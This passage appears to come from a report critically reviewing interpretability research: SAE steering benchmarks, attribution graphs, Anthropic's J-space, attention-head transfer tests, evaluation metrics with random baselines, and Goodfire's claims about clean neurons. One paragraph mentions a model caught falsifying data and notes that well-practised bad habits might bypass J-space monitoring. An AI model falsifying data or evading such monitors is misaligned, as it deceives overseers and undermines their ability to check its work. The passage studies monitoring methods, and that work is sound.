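In SAEs' defense, they can find concepts nobody thought of, while the supervised methods can only look for concepts somebody has already named. Wu and colleagues also had a stake in the ranking, because they had invented ReFT-r1, which did best of the methods that steer with a single direction. They give jailbreaks (prompts that talk a model out of its rules) as one reason to want an alternative to prompting, but AxBench doesn't test resistance to them.

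In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer a partial rebuttal. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball", and matched each tag to the features whose activity best predicted it. They filtered the matches for features likely to affect the output, kept the top 50, and tuned the steering strength for each one. SAE steering then came close to LoRA's score on AxBench but still scored below prompting.

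This suggests that AxBench understated what a well-labelled feature can do. But Wu and colleagues sampled their concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept the features that looked most promising, so the two results average over different kinds of populations. Their subtitle, that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines", is an existence claim. They also suggest that prompting may be an unfair baseline, because developers train these models to follow instructions. That matters for a scientific comparison of methods, but it should matter little to a customer who wants to change the model's behaviour.

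### Building an attribution graph

Steering changes one feature at a time. An attribution graph is meant to show how multiple features combine to produce an answer, such as "Austin" in the Dallas example.

Lindsey and colleagues build the graph from a substitute network that copies the model imperfectly, so on each prompt they add error terms equal to the difference between the substitute's activity and the model's. Nobody can interpret the error terms, but including them shows how much the features leave unexplained. The researchers also copy the model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, and treat them as fixed.

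With these parts fixed, the influence of one feature on another is simple to compute:

influence of A on B = (activation of A) × (weight from A to B)

If a Texas feature has, for illustration, an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, it contributes 2 to that feature's input. The researchers compute such influences throughout the network, then prune the graph and group its features.

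The error terms and attention patterns are specific to one prompt, so the graph applies only to that prompt. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph also can't explain why the model attended to "Dallas".

Lindsey and colleagues then tested the graph on the real model, settling the labels and groups before they measured the results. The model named other state capitals when they suppressed the Dallas features, and gave answers that weren't capitals when they suppressed the "capital" features. They point out that some of the agreement between graph and experiment is automatic, because their procedure holds features in the earlier layers at the altered values. They therefore put most weight on changes in the model's final answer.

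### What the 2025 announcement kept

Near the beginning, the paper reports a success rate of about one prompt in four, but the researchers themselves judged success by whether they found the insight "satisfying". Anthropic's launch post included only some of the paper's qualifications.

| | Paper | Launch post |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | About a quarter of the prompts tried | Not given |
| Choice of cases | "undoubtedly a biased sample" | "simple tasks representative of ten crucial model behaviors" |
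| Planning rhymes | Planned-word features in about half of the poems | "Claude will plan what it will say many words ahead" |
| Dallas | Two-step reasoning alongside a shortcut | Combining facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response" |
| Coverage | A small fraction of the mechanisms, even in successful cases | "only captures a fraction of the total computation" |

"Representative" could just mean that each task is an example of some behaviour, but most readers will take it to mean "typical", which is close to the opposite of what the paper says. The Dallas line is more clearly wrong because it leaves out the shortcut.

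The post is frank in other respects. It warns that some of the mechanisms may be artifacts of the tools, and that it takes a person a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words. It also reports that the researchers set out to show that the model didn't plan its rhymes and found that it did, which makes wishful thinking a less likely explanation of that result.

Fortune published *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI's 'black box'* (Kahn, 2025) on the day of the launch. Kahn opens by crediting the researchers with a "fundamental breakthrough" in understanding "exactly how" language models work. Anthropic's post had described the two papers as "progress", and a method that gives insight into one prompt in four falls far short of showing "exactly how" the models work.

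### The J-space and its showcase swaps

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which reported that Claude has a small set of internal patterns that it uses for silent reasoning and can put into words. Gurnee and colleagues call this set the J-space, after the Jacobian, a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly.

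For each layer, they computed how a small change in the model's activity at one token affects its final-layer activity at that token and later ones. They averaged this over a thousand prompts to get a matrix *J*. To read an activity *x*, the software computes

word scores = *U* · norm(*J x*)

where norm is a rescaling step and *U* is the matrix the model itself uses to turn its final activity into scores for possible next words. The highest-scoring words are those that *x* would, on average, dispose the model to say now or later. When the model reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list includes "spider", although that word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

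Each word therefore has its own direction, and the researchers can swap two of them by measuring how much of each is present and exchanging the two amounts. They leave the rest of the activity alone. After they swapped "spider" for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the launch post, presents this example and a second one. In the second, the researchers asked the model for the capital, language, continent and currency of France, and swapped "France" for "China" in the same way each time. It answered Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. Anthropic concludes that all four calculations read from one shared representation.

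The paper reports how often such swaps work, which the post omits. Gurnee and colleagues tested countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions per category and 12 swaps per question. The right answer for the new item ranked first in 76 of 192 trials (40%). Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101 (53%). Swaps worked most reliably for countries, the category of the post's showcase example, and poorly for number words. In a separate test on 50 two-step questions like the one about the spider, swaps succeeded 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

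These are good results, because a swap counted as a success only if the expected answer ranked above every other word in the model's vocabulary, which would rarely happen by luck. Anthropic could have included the 40% success rate in its post without weakening the claim that such swaps are possible, and readers would have learned that most swaps failed at normal strength.

The failures were concentrated where the original word had been only weakly present in the J-space. For number words, Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether the model calculates with small numbers outside the J-space or represents them inside it in a form their method misses.

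Anthropic kept several other limitations in the post. It says that the method is undoubtedly imperfect and can only find concepts with a single-token name, and that the experiments don't show Claude can feel anything. It omits the paper's warning that some of the word lists make no sense and that nobody has systematically measured how often this happens.

A more important difference between the post and the paper concerns safety. The post shows the method being used to catch a model that was falsifying data, and expresses optimism about finding problems that other monitoring would miss. In the paper, Gurnee and colleagues decline to claim that monitoring the J-space is sufficient. Their experiments show that well-practised tasks, such as continuing a Spanish passage in Spanish, can bypass it, and they note that a well-practised bad habit might too.

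Anthropic also asked outsiders to comment before publication. Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the theory of human consciousness that the J-space work draws on. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they mention that the research report was still changing as they wrote, partly in response to their questions.

Press coverage of this subject was better than one might expect. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) has a whimsical headline but states near the top that Anthropic "hasn't shown that Claude feels or experiences anything". Other coverage was evidently less careful, since *J-Space* (2026), posted on the AI platform Hugging Face a week later, refers to headlines claiming that Anthropic had found consciousness.

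### A stress test for attention heads

Researchers also assign roles to attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. They might call one an addition head because removing it damages addition, restoring its activity repairs the damage, and they can tell from that activity whether the prompt is an addition problem. In June 2026 Philip Quirke, of the AI company Martian, tested whether such a head carries the operation. If so, moving its activity from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt should make the model add.

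Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, used three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families) and five kinds of task: arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. Quirke ran the full transfer test on roughly eight of the 15 combinations of model and task.

Clock arithmetic in Qwen is the most instructive case. When Quirke switched off the five attention heads that mattered most to this task, the probability of the correct answer fell by a factor of about 6.5 on average, compared with at most 1.6 for other kinds of prompt. Across Qwen's tasks, a simple classifier identified the kind of task from the selected heads' activity with 77% to 91% accuracy. Restoring the leading head's normal activity while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. By the usual standards of evidence,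 this head is involved in choosing the operation.

Quirke then moved the head's activity from a time-addition prompt into a matched time-subtraction prompt, which made the source prompt's answer about 3.4 times as likely (a rise of 1.209 in log-probability). A control transfer from a prompt that asked for the same operation as the target produced a larger rise of 1.338, or about 3.8 times. The head was therefore carrying something general about the source prompt rather than anything specific to addition. Without the control, a researcher could easily have published the first result as proof of an addition head.

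The other cases mostly showed smaller effects. In Llama, restoring one head repaired all the damage on digit tasks, but moving it between prompts changed the log-probability by only 0.001. Quirke lists eight heads or groups of heads that passed the first three tests, and all eight failed the fourth.

A failed transfer might mean that the head carries no such operation, or that the test can't detect one. To check, Quirke tried the technique on internal states already known to be reusable. Transferring one of these states raised Qwen's success on comparison tasks from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. In a tiny model trained for the purpose, a transfer could override the prompt's instruction in one of three training runs, where success rose from 4% to 94%, against 33% for the best random control. The other two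 runs never formed a suitable state to transfer. The main test required an attention head in a full-sized model to override a clear instruction, and neither check involved that. Quirke therefore concludes only that the first three kinds of evidence don't establish portable operations, not that such operations are absent.

The Dallas experiment did include a transfer between prompts, since the California features came from a question about Oakland, and the J-space swaps in effect do the same. Both move content, such as a state or an animal, rather than an operation like addition, so Quirke's result doesn't contradict them. A similar worry applies to them, though, because the "ant" direction might contain a little of the answer "6". Gurnee and colleagues checked this by comparing swaps of the intermediate word with swaps of the answer itself. The intermediate swaps took effect about 17% earlier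 in the model's layers, which would not have happened if they worked only by inserting the answer.

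## Summary scores and comparison with random baselines

A team can report an average score over a random sample of features instead of showing features or circuits it chose. This removes one kind of selection, but the team still chooses the score and what to compare it with. An interpretability score of 0.90 out of 1 is less impressive when a partly random version of the same tool scores 0.87, as happened in one of the tests below.

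### How language models grade labels

A large SAE has too many features for people to label, so language models label them instead. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, published an open-source version of this procedure in 2024. The group estimated that interpreting 1.5 million features of GPT-2 this way would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

One language model receives passages that activate a feature, with the responsible tokens marked, and writes a label. A second model, the grader, receives only the label and some new passages, and predicts which passages activate the feature. In a test called detection, the grader receives 50 passages that activate the feature, five from each tenth of its activation range, and 20 random passages that don't. A grader that always answered yes would be right on 50 of the 70, or 71%. EleutherAI therefore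 averages the accuracy on the two groups, which would give that grader 50%. In another test, fuzzing, every passage activates the feature, but some have the wrong tokens marked, and the grader must identify the correctly marked ones.

EleutherAI's scores, like OpenAI's for GPT-2 XL, rarely catch labels that are too broad, because random passages seldom include text that fits the label but doesn't activate the feature. EleutherAI also ran a harder test on 300 labels, in which a model wrote new sentences to fit each label. For a significant fraction of the labels, the sentences didn't activate the feature.

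The choice of examples also affects the score. Labels based only on top-activating examples were narrower and scored worse than labels based on examples from the whole range of activations. A label based on inputs can leave out what a feature does to the output, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) adds a score based on intervening on the feature. This method explains some features that the others miss.

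### Explained variance

Explained variance measures how closely an SAE copies the model's activity. If *x* is the activity and *x̂* the SAE's copy,

explained variance = 1 − (average squared distance from *x* to *x̂*) / (average squared distance from *x* to its mean)

An SAE that always returned the mean would score 0, and one that copied the activity perfectly would score 1. If the average squared distance is 100 between the activity and its mean, and 15 between the activity and the SAE's copies, the score is 0.85.

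A high score may not mean that the SAE has found the model's real features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using artificial data whose true features they knew. These features were 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, and each data point was the sum of about 20 of them in varying amounts. They then trained four types of SAE, giving each the correct number of features (3,200) and the correct number active at a time (about 20). They counted a true feature as recovered if some SAE feature had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it (1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles).

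In the more realistic version of the test, some features were far more common than others. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost exclusively the most common ones. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%, a difference that explained variance did not reveal. When every feature was equally common, one type explained 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of 3,200 features, while TopK recovered 99.9%. The artificial features occurred independently of one another, unlike real features. Korznikov and colleagues think this independence made the task easier.

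Explained variance can also reward an SAE for copying activity that hardly matters to the model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes an SAE that used 593 features for the area around one high-variance direction. Changing the activity along that direction, except at the first token, barely affected the model's output. An SAE also trained to preserve the output used two features there.

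### Loss recovered

Loss recovered is meant to fix this problem by measuring what happens to the model's predictions. Researchers replace the activity at one layer with the SAE's copy, let the model continue from there, and record its loss. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. They then place the result on a scale between the intact model and a damaged one:

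loss recovered = (*L*(damaged) − *L*(SAE)) / (*L*(damaged) − *L*(intact))

The usual way to damage the model is to set all the activations at that layer to zero. When the SAE is applied to the residual stream, this destroys nearly everything the model has computed about the text. The resulting loss may be no better than that of a model that gives 50,000 tokens equal probability, which is ln 50,000 ≈ 10.8, so almost any SAE looks good by comparison.

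Suppose, for illustration, that the intact model has a loss of 2.0 and the SAE raises it to 2.3. The same SAE can then have very different scores:

| Reference point | Loss at the reference point | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Activity replaced by zeros | 11.0 | 97% |
| Activity replaced by its average | 7.0 | 94% |
| A model trained with a tenth of the computing power | 2.3 | 0% |

The last row corresponds to a real result. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) cites a finding by Gao and colleagues that inserting an SAE into GPT-4 raised its loss to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute, a 90% reduction in effective compute. When the baseline replaces activations with zeros, an increase of that size can still give a loss recovered of well over 90%. By the same formula, a different and much weaker model with a loss of 3.0 would have a loss recovered of 89% relative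 to the stronger model.

The percentage also doesn't reflect how much harder each further reduction in loss becomes. Going from 2.5 to 2.0 takes far more training than going from 5.0 to 4.5, but the two improvements count the same on this scale. The GPT-4 figure is for a single SAE. Tracing a computation through several layers requires inserting several SAEs, and their errors may accumulate.

Effective compute has drawbacks. Estimating it takes a lot of compute, because it requires a series of smaller models to show how loss falls with training, and the conversion is imprecise. An SAE that badly damages the model may also contain a feature that works as a detector. At a minimum, a team should publish the raw losses and state its reference point. Shi and colleagues note that some studies use zeros as the reference point and others use the average activity, so their percentages can't be compared.

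### SAEs trained on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did for SAEs what the 2018 randomisation tests did for saliency maps. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model
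- the model as it was before any training
- the model with every weight replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place (an embedding is the list of numbers a model looks up for each token)
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random numbers in place of embeddings, so that a word never looked the same twice.

They drew 100 features at random from each SAE and had a Llama model with 70 billion parameters write and grade the labels, mainly by fuzzing. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest, the randomised versions scored relatively low. Explained variance followed a broadly similar pattern, with the randomised versions generally closer to the trained model than to the control. (Loss recovered is meaningless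 here, because a random model predicts text terribly with or without an SAE.)

A random network can produce interpretable features because the text going into it already has structure. Suppose each token's embedding is a sum of a few underlying features, *x* = *Dz*, where *z* is a list of mostly zeros and the columns of *D* are the features' directions. A random layer *W* turns this into

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*

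Only the directions have changed, so an SAE can still find *z* even though the network has learned nothing. Real networks include steps that this equation leaves out. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks preserve such structure or even add to it, but they don't claim to know which effect explains their main result.

The features did differ between versions. Those from randomised models tended to respond to a single word. One feature in an untrained model was active on "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches, training equipment or Asics running shoes. A label for such a feature is easy to write and grade. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. Some of these still had accurate labels, but the average score does not give them any more weight than single-word features.

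Bricken and colleagues ran a similar control on their tiny model in 2023. They too found many single-word features in the randomised version and couldn't make much sense of the rest, but their automated scores did separate the two models. Heap and colleagues think the difference is partly due to model size.

The paper claims only that average scores fail to show SAEs finding more in a trained model than in a random one, not that SAEs find nothing more. The experiments used one family of models, one collection of text and one model to write the labels. The paper's new title, which attributes the result to the metrics, describes the evidence better than the earlier one, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. One appendix supports the new title well, since a much smaller SAE did clearly worse on explained variance and loss recovered but had about the same interpretability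 score.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active and how strongly, and a decoder, which holds the features' directions. They compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines:

- *Frozen decoder.* The directions are random and stay that way, and the encoder learns to make use of them.
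- *Frozen encoder.* Random numbers fix the patterns that each feature responds to, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the directions.
- *Soft-frozen decoder.* The directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

The interpretability test scores 200 random features from each SAE on passages, half of which activate the feature, so guessing would score 0.5. The probing test finds the single feature that best separates, say, positive reviews from negative ones, and measures its accuracy. The editing test copies feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at preserving everything else, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5.

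The paper's headline is that the baselines match trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But the probing and editing figures come from different baselines. These are the results for one type of SAE in the middle of Gemma 2 (the 2-billion-parameter version), averaged over three training runs:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing with one feature | Probing with five features | Editing |
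|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No baseline matches the trained SAE on every test. The frozen decoder comes close on probing, but on editing it is barely better than doing nothing. The soft-frozen decoder matches the SAE on editing but falls behind on probing. Picking the best of several noisy baselines for each test is a form of selection that favours the baselines.

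The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a similarity of exactly 0.8 to its random start *r* has the form

*d* = 0.8*r* + 0.6*u*

where *u* can be any direction at right angles to *r*. Training can therefore give *d* a similarity of about 0.6 with a real feature. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 1/√2304 ≈ 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has essentially no chance of lying within the permitted range of any starting point. That is true, but a partial match may be enough to score well. A stricter limit of 0.95, which cuts the possible similarity to about 0.31, lowered the editing score only to 0.681, so the objection weakens their result without disposing of it.

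Across two Gemma layers and one Llama layer, the trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, in 21 of 30 on probing with one feature, and in 20 of 30 on editing. The editing scores are hard to interpret outside the layer in the table, because in the other layers both the trained SAEs and the baselines scored close to 0.5.

The narrow gaps on probing are still damaging. The test searches 73,728 features for the one that best fits a concept, and as with the 500 neurons, some will fit by chance. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger conclusion.

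### Tests that random versions fail

Trained SAEs clearly beat random controls on some tests, particularly where researchers know what the features should be. For example, a language model trained on transcripts of chess games has to keep track of the board, and researchers can work out where each piece is from the moves. Shi and colleagues report results from Karvonen and colleagues (2024), who measured how well individual SAE features identified facts about the board (coverage) and how well the features together could reconstruct it. The table also gives scores for linear probes trained on the model's activity.

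| | SAE on the trained model | SAE on a random model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| Board reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

The score could still be misleading. At an early layer, where the model has computed little about the board, reconstruction scored 0.52, but most of that came from pieces that hadn't moved. When the researchers left out pieces on their starting squares, the score fell to 0.01.

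Shi and colleagues report that a frozen decoder also did much worse than trained SAEs in a test on GPT-2. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", and the researchers tested whether changing a few features could control which name it chose.

Later work has started to include these baselines. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies SAEs to the lists of numbers that two AI systems, AlphaEarth and Tessera, use to describe places on the Earth's surface. On AlphaEarth, an SAE that chose 16 of 1,024 random directions for each place explained 78% of the variance, while the first 16 principal components (a standard statistical summary) explained 70%. Without the random baseline, a reader would probably have attributed the whole advantage over principal components to training. Training did help, since the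 trained SAEs beat every baseline. On Tessera, they left 8.4% of the variance unexplained, compared with 47% for the random directions.

### What a score needs beside it

A score means little without the score of a randomised control and that of the best simple alternative. The chess results include both, so a reader can work out how much of the distance between them the SAE covered:

coverage: (0.48 − 0.11) / (0.98 − 0.11) ≈ 43%

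board reconstruction: (0.85 − 0.01) / (0.98 − 0.01) ≈ 87%

The comparison puts the SAE at a slight disadvantage, because the probes were trained on labelled examples of what to look for. It is still fair for a customer who already knows what to look for, such as personal data or signs of fraud, and for that customer the simple probes often do better. Shi and colleagues cite a study by Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) in which classifiers built on SAE features did worse on average than ordinary logistic regression. This was true when the training data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, and when the test data differed from the training data. AxBench reached a similar conclusion about steering. The SAE classifiers did do better on some individual datasets, and a vendor could truthfully report only those.

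The control has to match the claim. Besides fully random networks and shuffled labels, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists narrower controls, such as resetting a single block of layers to test whether the finding depends on that block. Many of these controls require no retraining, and 20 random versions can be enough for a conventional significance test. If the real result beats all 20, the *p*-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

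Comparing SAEs whose scores differ only slightly also requires repeated runs. Shi and colleagues describe an audit of SAEBench, a widely used set of tests, in which the standard deviation across repeated runs of the same SAE ranged from 0.2% to 23% of the score, depending on the test. Only 7 of 34 versions of the tests could reliably tell similar SAEs apart. On artificial data, one test ranked a perfect SAE, which the auditor built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones, an error that more runs would not fix.

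Frozen baselines take more compute than most controls because they have to be trained. Each SAE in the Korznikov study took about 12 hours to train on one high-end processor, and adding all three baselines roughly quadruples that time. The extra compute is trivial for a 2-billion-parameter model but could be substantial for an SAE with tens of millions of features. A company could reasonably run the baselines on a smaller SAE if it reports doing so.

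## What interpretability companies claimed and what was tested

One of Goodfire's claims is unusually easy to trace because it went from an essay to a technical paper to an outside test in about six weeks. Cammarata's essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, appeared on 15 October 2026, a companion paper on 10 November and the outside test on 28 November. The company's product claims are harder to trace.

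### The 90% estimate

Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, often with smaller related ones. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

A pole is one side of a neuron's range. Each neuron in a model like this computes two numbers from its input, a gate *g* and a second value *u*, and multiplies them:

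activation = SiLU(*g*) × *u*

The SiLU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. With *g* = 4, the activation is about 7.9 if *u* is 2 and about −7.9 if *u* is −2. The text that makes a neuron strongly positive may be unrelated to the text that makes it strongly negative, so Cammarata counts the two sides separately.

Counting each pole separately is reasonable, but it gives a higher pass rate than counting whole neurons would. If 10% of poles fail, between 10% and 20% of neurons have at least one failing pole, depending on how often both poles of the same neuron fail. Also, a neuron with one function at each pole has two functions in total.

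Cammarata explains in a long note that the share depends on how deep in the network the neuron is, what the reader considers "one thing", and especially how weak an activation still counts. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him. In the sets Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons weren't arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations. He calls these sets "relatively small samples" and doesn't give their size. He had removed the overall score from a draft, but early reviewers felt lost without a rough number.

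The definitions probably matter more than the sample size. If 90 of 100 randomly chosen poles had one main job, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 83% to 94%, which is narrow enough for most purposes, but what the 90 had in common would be much less clear. Cammarata thinks most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity comes from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron's job branches out during training. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only the first and last would call them unrelated. Unless two careful judges had agreed beforehand how many steps to allow, they could disagree about this neuron without either making a mistake.

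The way researchers correct errors can also bias the results. An automated tool reported that a neuron for the Titanic had unrelated jobs. Inspection showed that the neuron was often detecting that the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it looked only at earlier text. Cammarata writes that apparently unrelated jobs almost always turn out this way. He may be right, but if researchers re-examine only the neurons that seem to have unrelated jobs, the corrections can only raise the figure. A fair audit would also re-examine some of the neurons that seem to have a single job.

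Cammarata contrasts his estimate with two results from 2023. Anthropic's rater gave the median neuron of a tiny model 0 out of 14, and a project he started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The model, the tools and the question all changed between the 1.7% and 90% figures, so the difference doesn't measure improvement. An automated interpretability score and a researcher's judgment of whether a neuron has one main job can give different answers for the same neuron.

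Cammarata's experiments on image models are a better test of the theory because the result could have gone either way. Superposition predicts that a smaller network should mix more unrelated things in each neuron. Cammarata trained versions of an improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that the small ones instead learned coarser categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. However, the experiments used an image classifier, and most of the interest in the essay was about language models.

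### From a working hypothesis to "99%"

Cammarata calls the essay "a working hypothesis", but he doesn't qualify its title or the statement under it that "we can now understand most neurons" in models with up to trillions of parameters. He reports similar findings for the largest models, such as Kimi K3, but leaves the details to the companion paper, whose abstract describes only one model, with 35 billion parameters.

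Within a day of the essay's publication, the Chinese technology site Leiphone claimed in a headline that AI is not a black box and that 99% of its neurons are clearly visible (*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*). The closest figure in the essay is 99–100% easily interpretable neurons, in the last layer of one improved image model. Cammarata's estimate for a language model was nine points lower and came with the note about thresholds.

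IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) was more careful. It named the model under Cammarata's photograph and put a critic's objection directly below the headline. But its statement that "most neurons are readable" leaves out the thresholds and the fact that the audit was preliminary.

MIT Technology Review interviewed Cammarata and collected reactions, which *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises. One researcher called the essay a major moment in scientific history, and another called it the most important AI paper of the year. Three well-known researchers disagreed:

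- Christopher Potts of Stanford, besides calling the essay little more than a hunch, said that it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier.
- Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. He thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field.
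- Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. According to IBTimes UK, he also thought it stretched the word "readable" too far.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, because they measure different things. Cammarata is counting parts that have a short description, while Hilton is estimating how much of the model's working anyone can explain, including how the parts combine. Someone could label every component on a circuit board correctly and still not know what the board does. Hilton's figure is no more precise than Cammarata's, since there is no agreed way to count "inner workings", but a safety team is more likely to ask about what Hilton is estimating.

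Nanda's reaction is less surprising given that his team had moved the year before from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to solving particular safety problems directly, a change announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). By that standard, cleaner neurons matter only if they have a practical use. The essay mostly argues that the outlook for such work has improved, which is a weaker claim than saying that a tool now works.

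Cammarata conceded to MIT Technology Review that some people had taken his claims too far. He said that the findings were not a full solution and that it was still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. The last point is a large concession, because superposition is a theory about combinations of neurons.

### What the companion paper measured

Tigges and colleagues, who include Cammarata, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is not the model behind the 90% estimate, so their paper can support the general picture but can't confirm that number. They also make the weaker claim that a "majority" of neurons have either one mode (a group of related uses) or one mode that matters far more than the others, and they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

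The model is a mixture of experts. In each layer, a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons, called experts, and the other experts stay off for that token. The paper's main results come from three kinds of test.

*Sparsity.* For each token, the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. With a starting loss of 2.0, that would be a rise to 2.058, and the probability the model typically gives to the right next token would fall by about 6%. Tigges and colleagues call this effect modest, but whether it is depends on the comparison. If, for illustration, each doubling of training compute cut the loss by 5%, a 2.9% rise would cancel the gain from slightly more than half a doubling.

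The paper finds that most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This shows that a small share of neurons has most of the influence on any one token. The result matters mainly because it justifies ignoring weak activations, where Cammarata's neurons are hardest to label. It doesn't show that anyone can understand the influential neurons, since a neuron might activate rarely and strongly on text with no describable pattern.

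AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. In a detection test, a second model used a description to predict whether the neuron would be active on a passage, and it was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. Random text makes the test easier because it rarely includes near misses. OpenAI's scores for GPT-2 XL have the same weakness.

A score of 95% can also overstate how useful a description is. Suppose the judge is wrong on 5% of the passages that activate the neuron and 5% of those that don't, and 1 passage in 1,000 activates it. In a collection of 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron, but it would also flag 4,995 of the others, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be right. A customer who wanted to use the description to search a large archive would need to know what share of the flags would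 be wrong at the neuron's true activation frequency, which accuracy on a test set doesn't show by itself.

In the simulation test, the researchers switched a neuron off, measured the damage, and then replaced its activity with values that a model had guessed from a description of the neuron. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that the best simulation could repair, which may be less than the total damage. If the best simulation could repair only 80% of the total, for example, the guessed values repaired about 58% of it. This is still the most demanding of the tests, because nobody can work out from a vague description how active the neuron should be on each word.

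In a further test, the descriptions enabled the agents to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions identify something that drives the neurons, but not that they are complete. An agent could write a sentence about Colorado that strongly activates a neuron without discovering the neuron's rare response to tornadoes.

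The paper also includes baselines with random directions, which matter because annotators found patterns in the top examples of random directions in BERT as often as in those of neurons. But the abstract gives its headline figures without the corresponding figures for random directions. A detection score of 95% would be impressive if descriptions of random directions scored 60%, and much less so if they scored 93%.

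### The test on 23 open models

All of the sparsity figures in Goodfire's paper came from one model, so an outside group that posts as inneratom-ai tested 23 models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026). The models had between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Six were mixtures of experts and 17 were dense, meaning that every neuron is available for every token. The group measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token if loss was allowed to rise by 2.9%.

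In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. For Google's Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. This agrees with Goodfire's picture, although even 21.5% is well above the 7.8% that Goodfire's figure implies. But the number of neurons needed rose in every family:

| Family | Parameters | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
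|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
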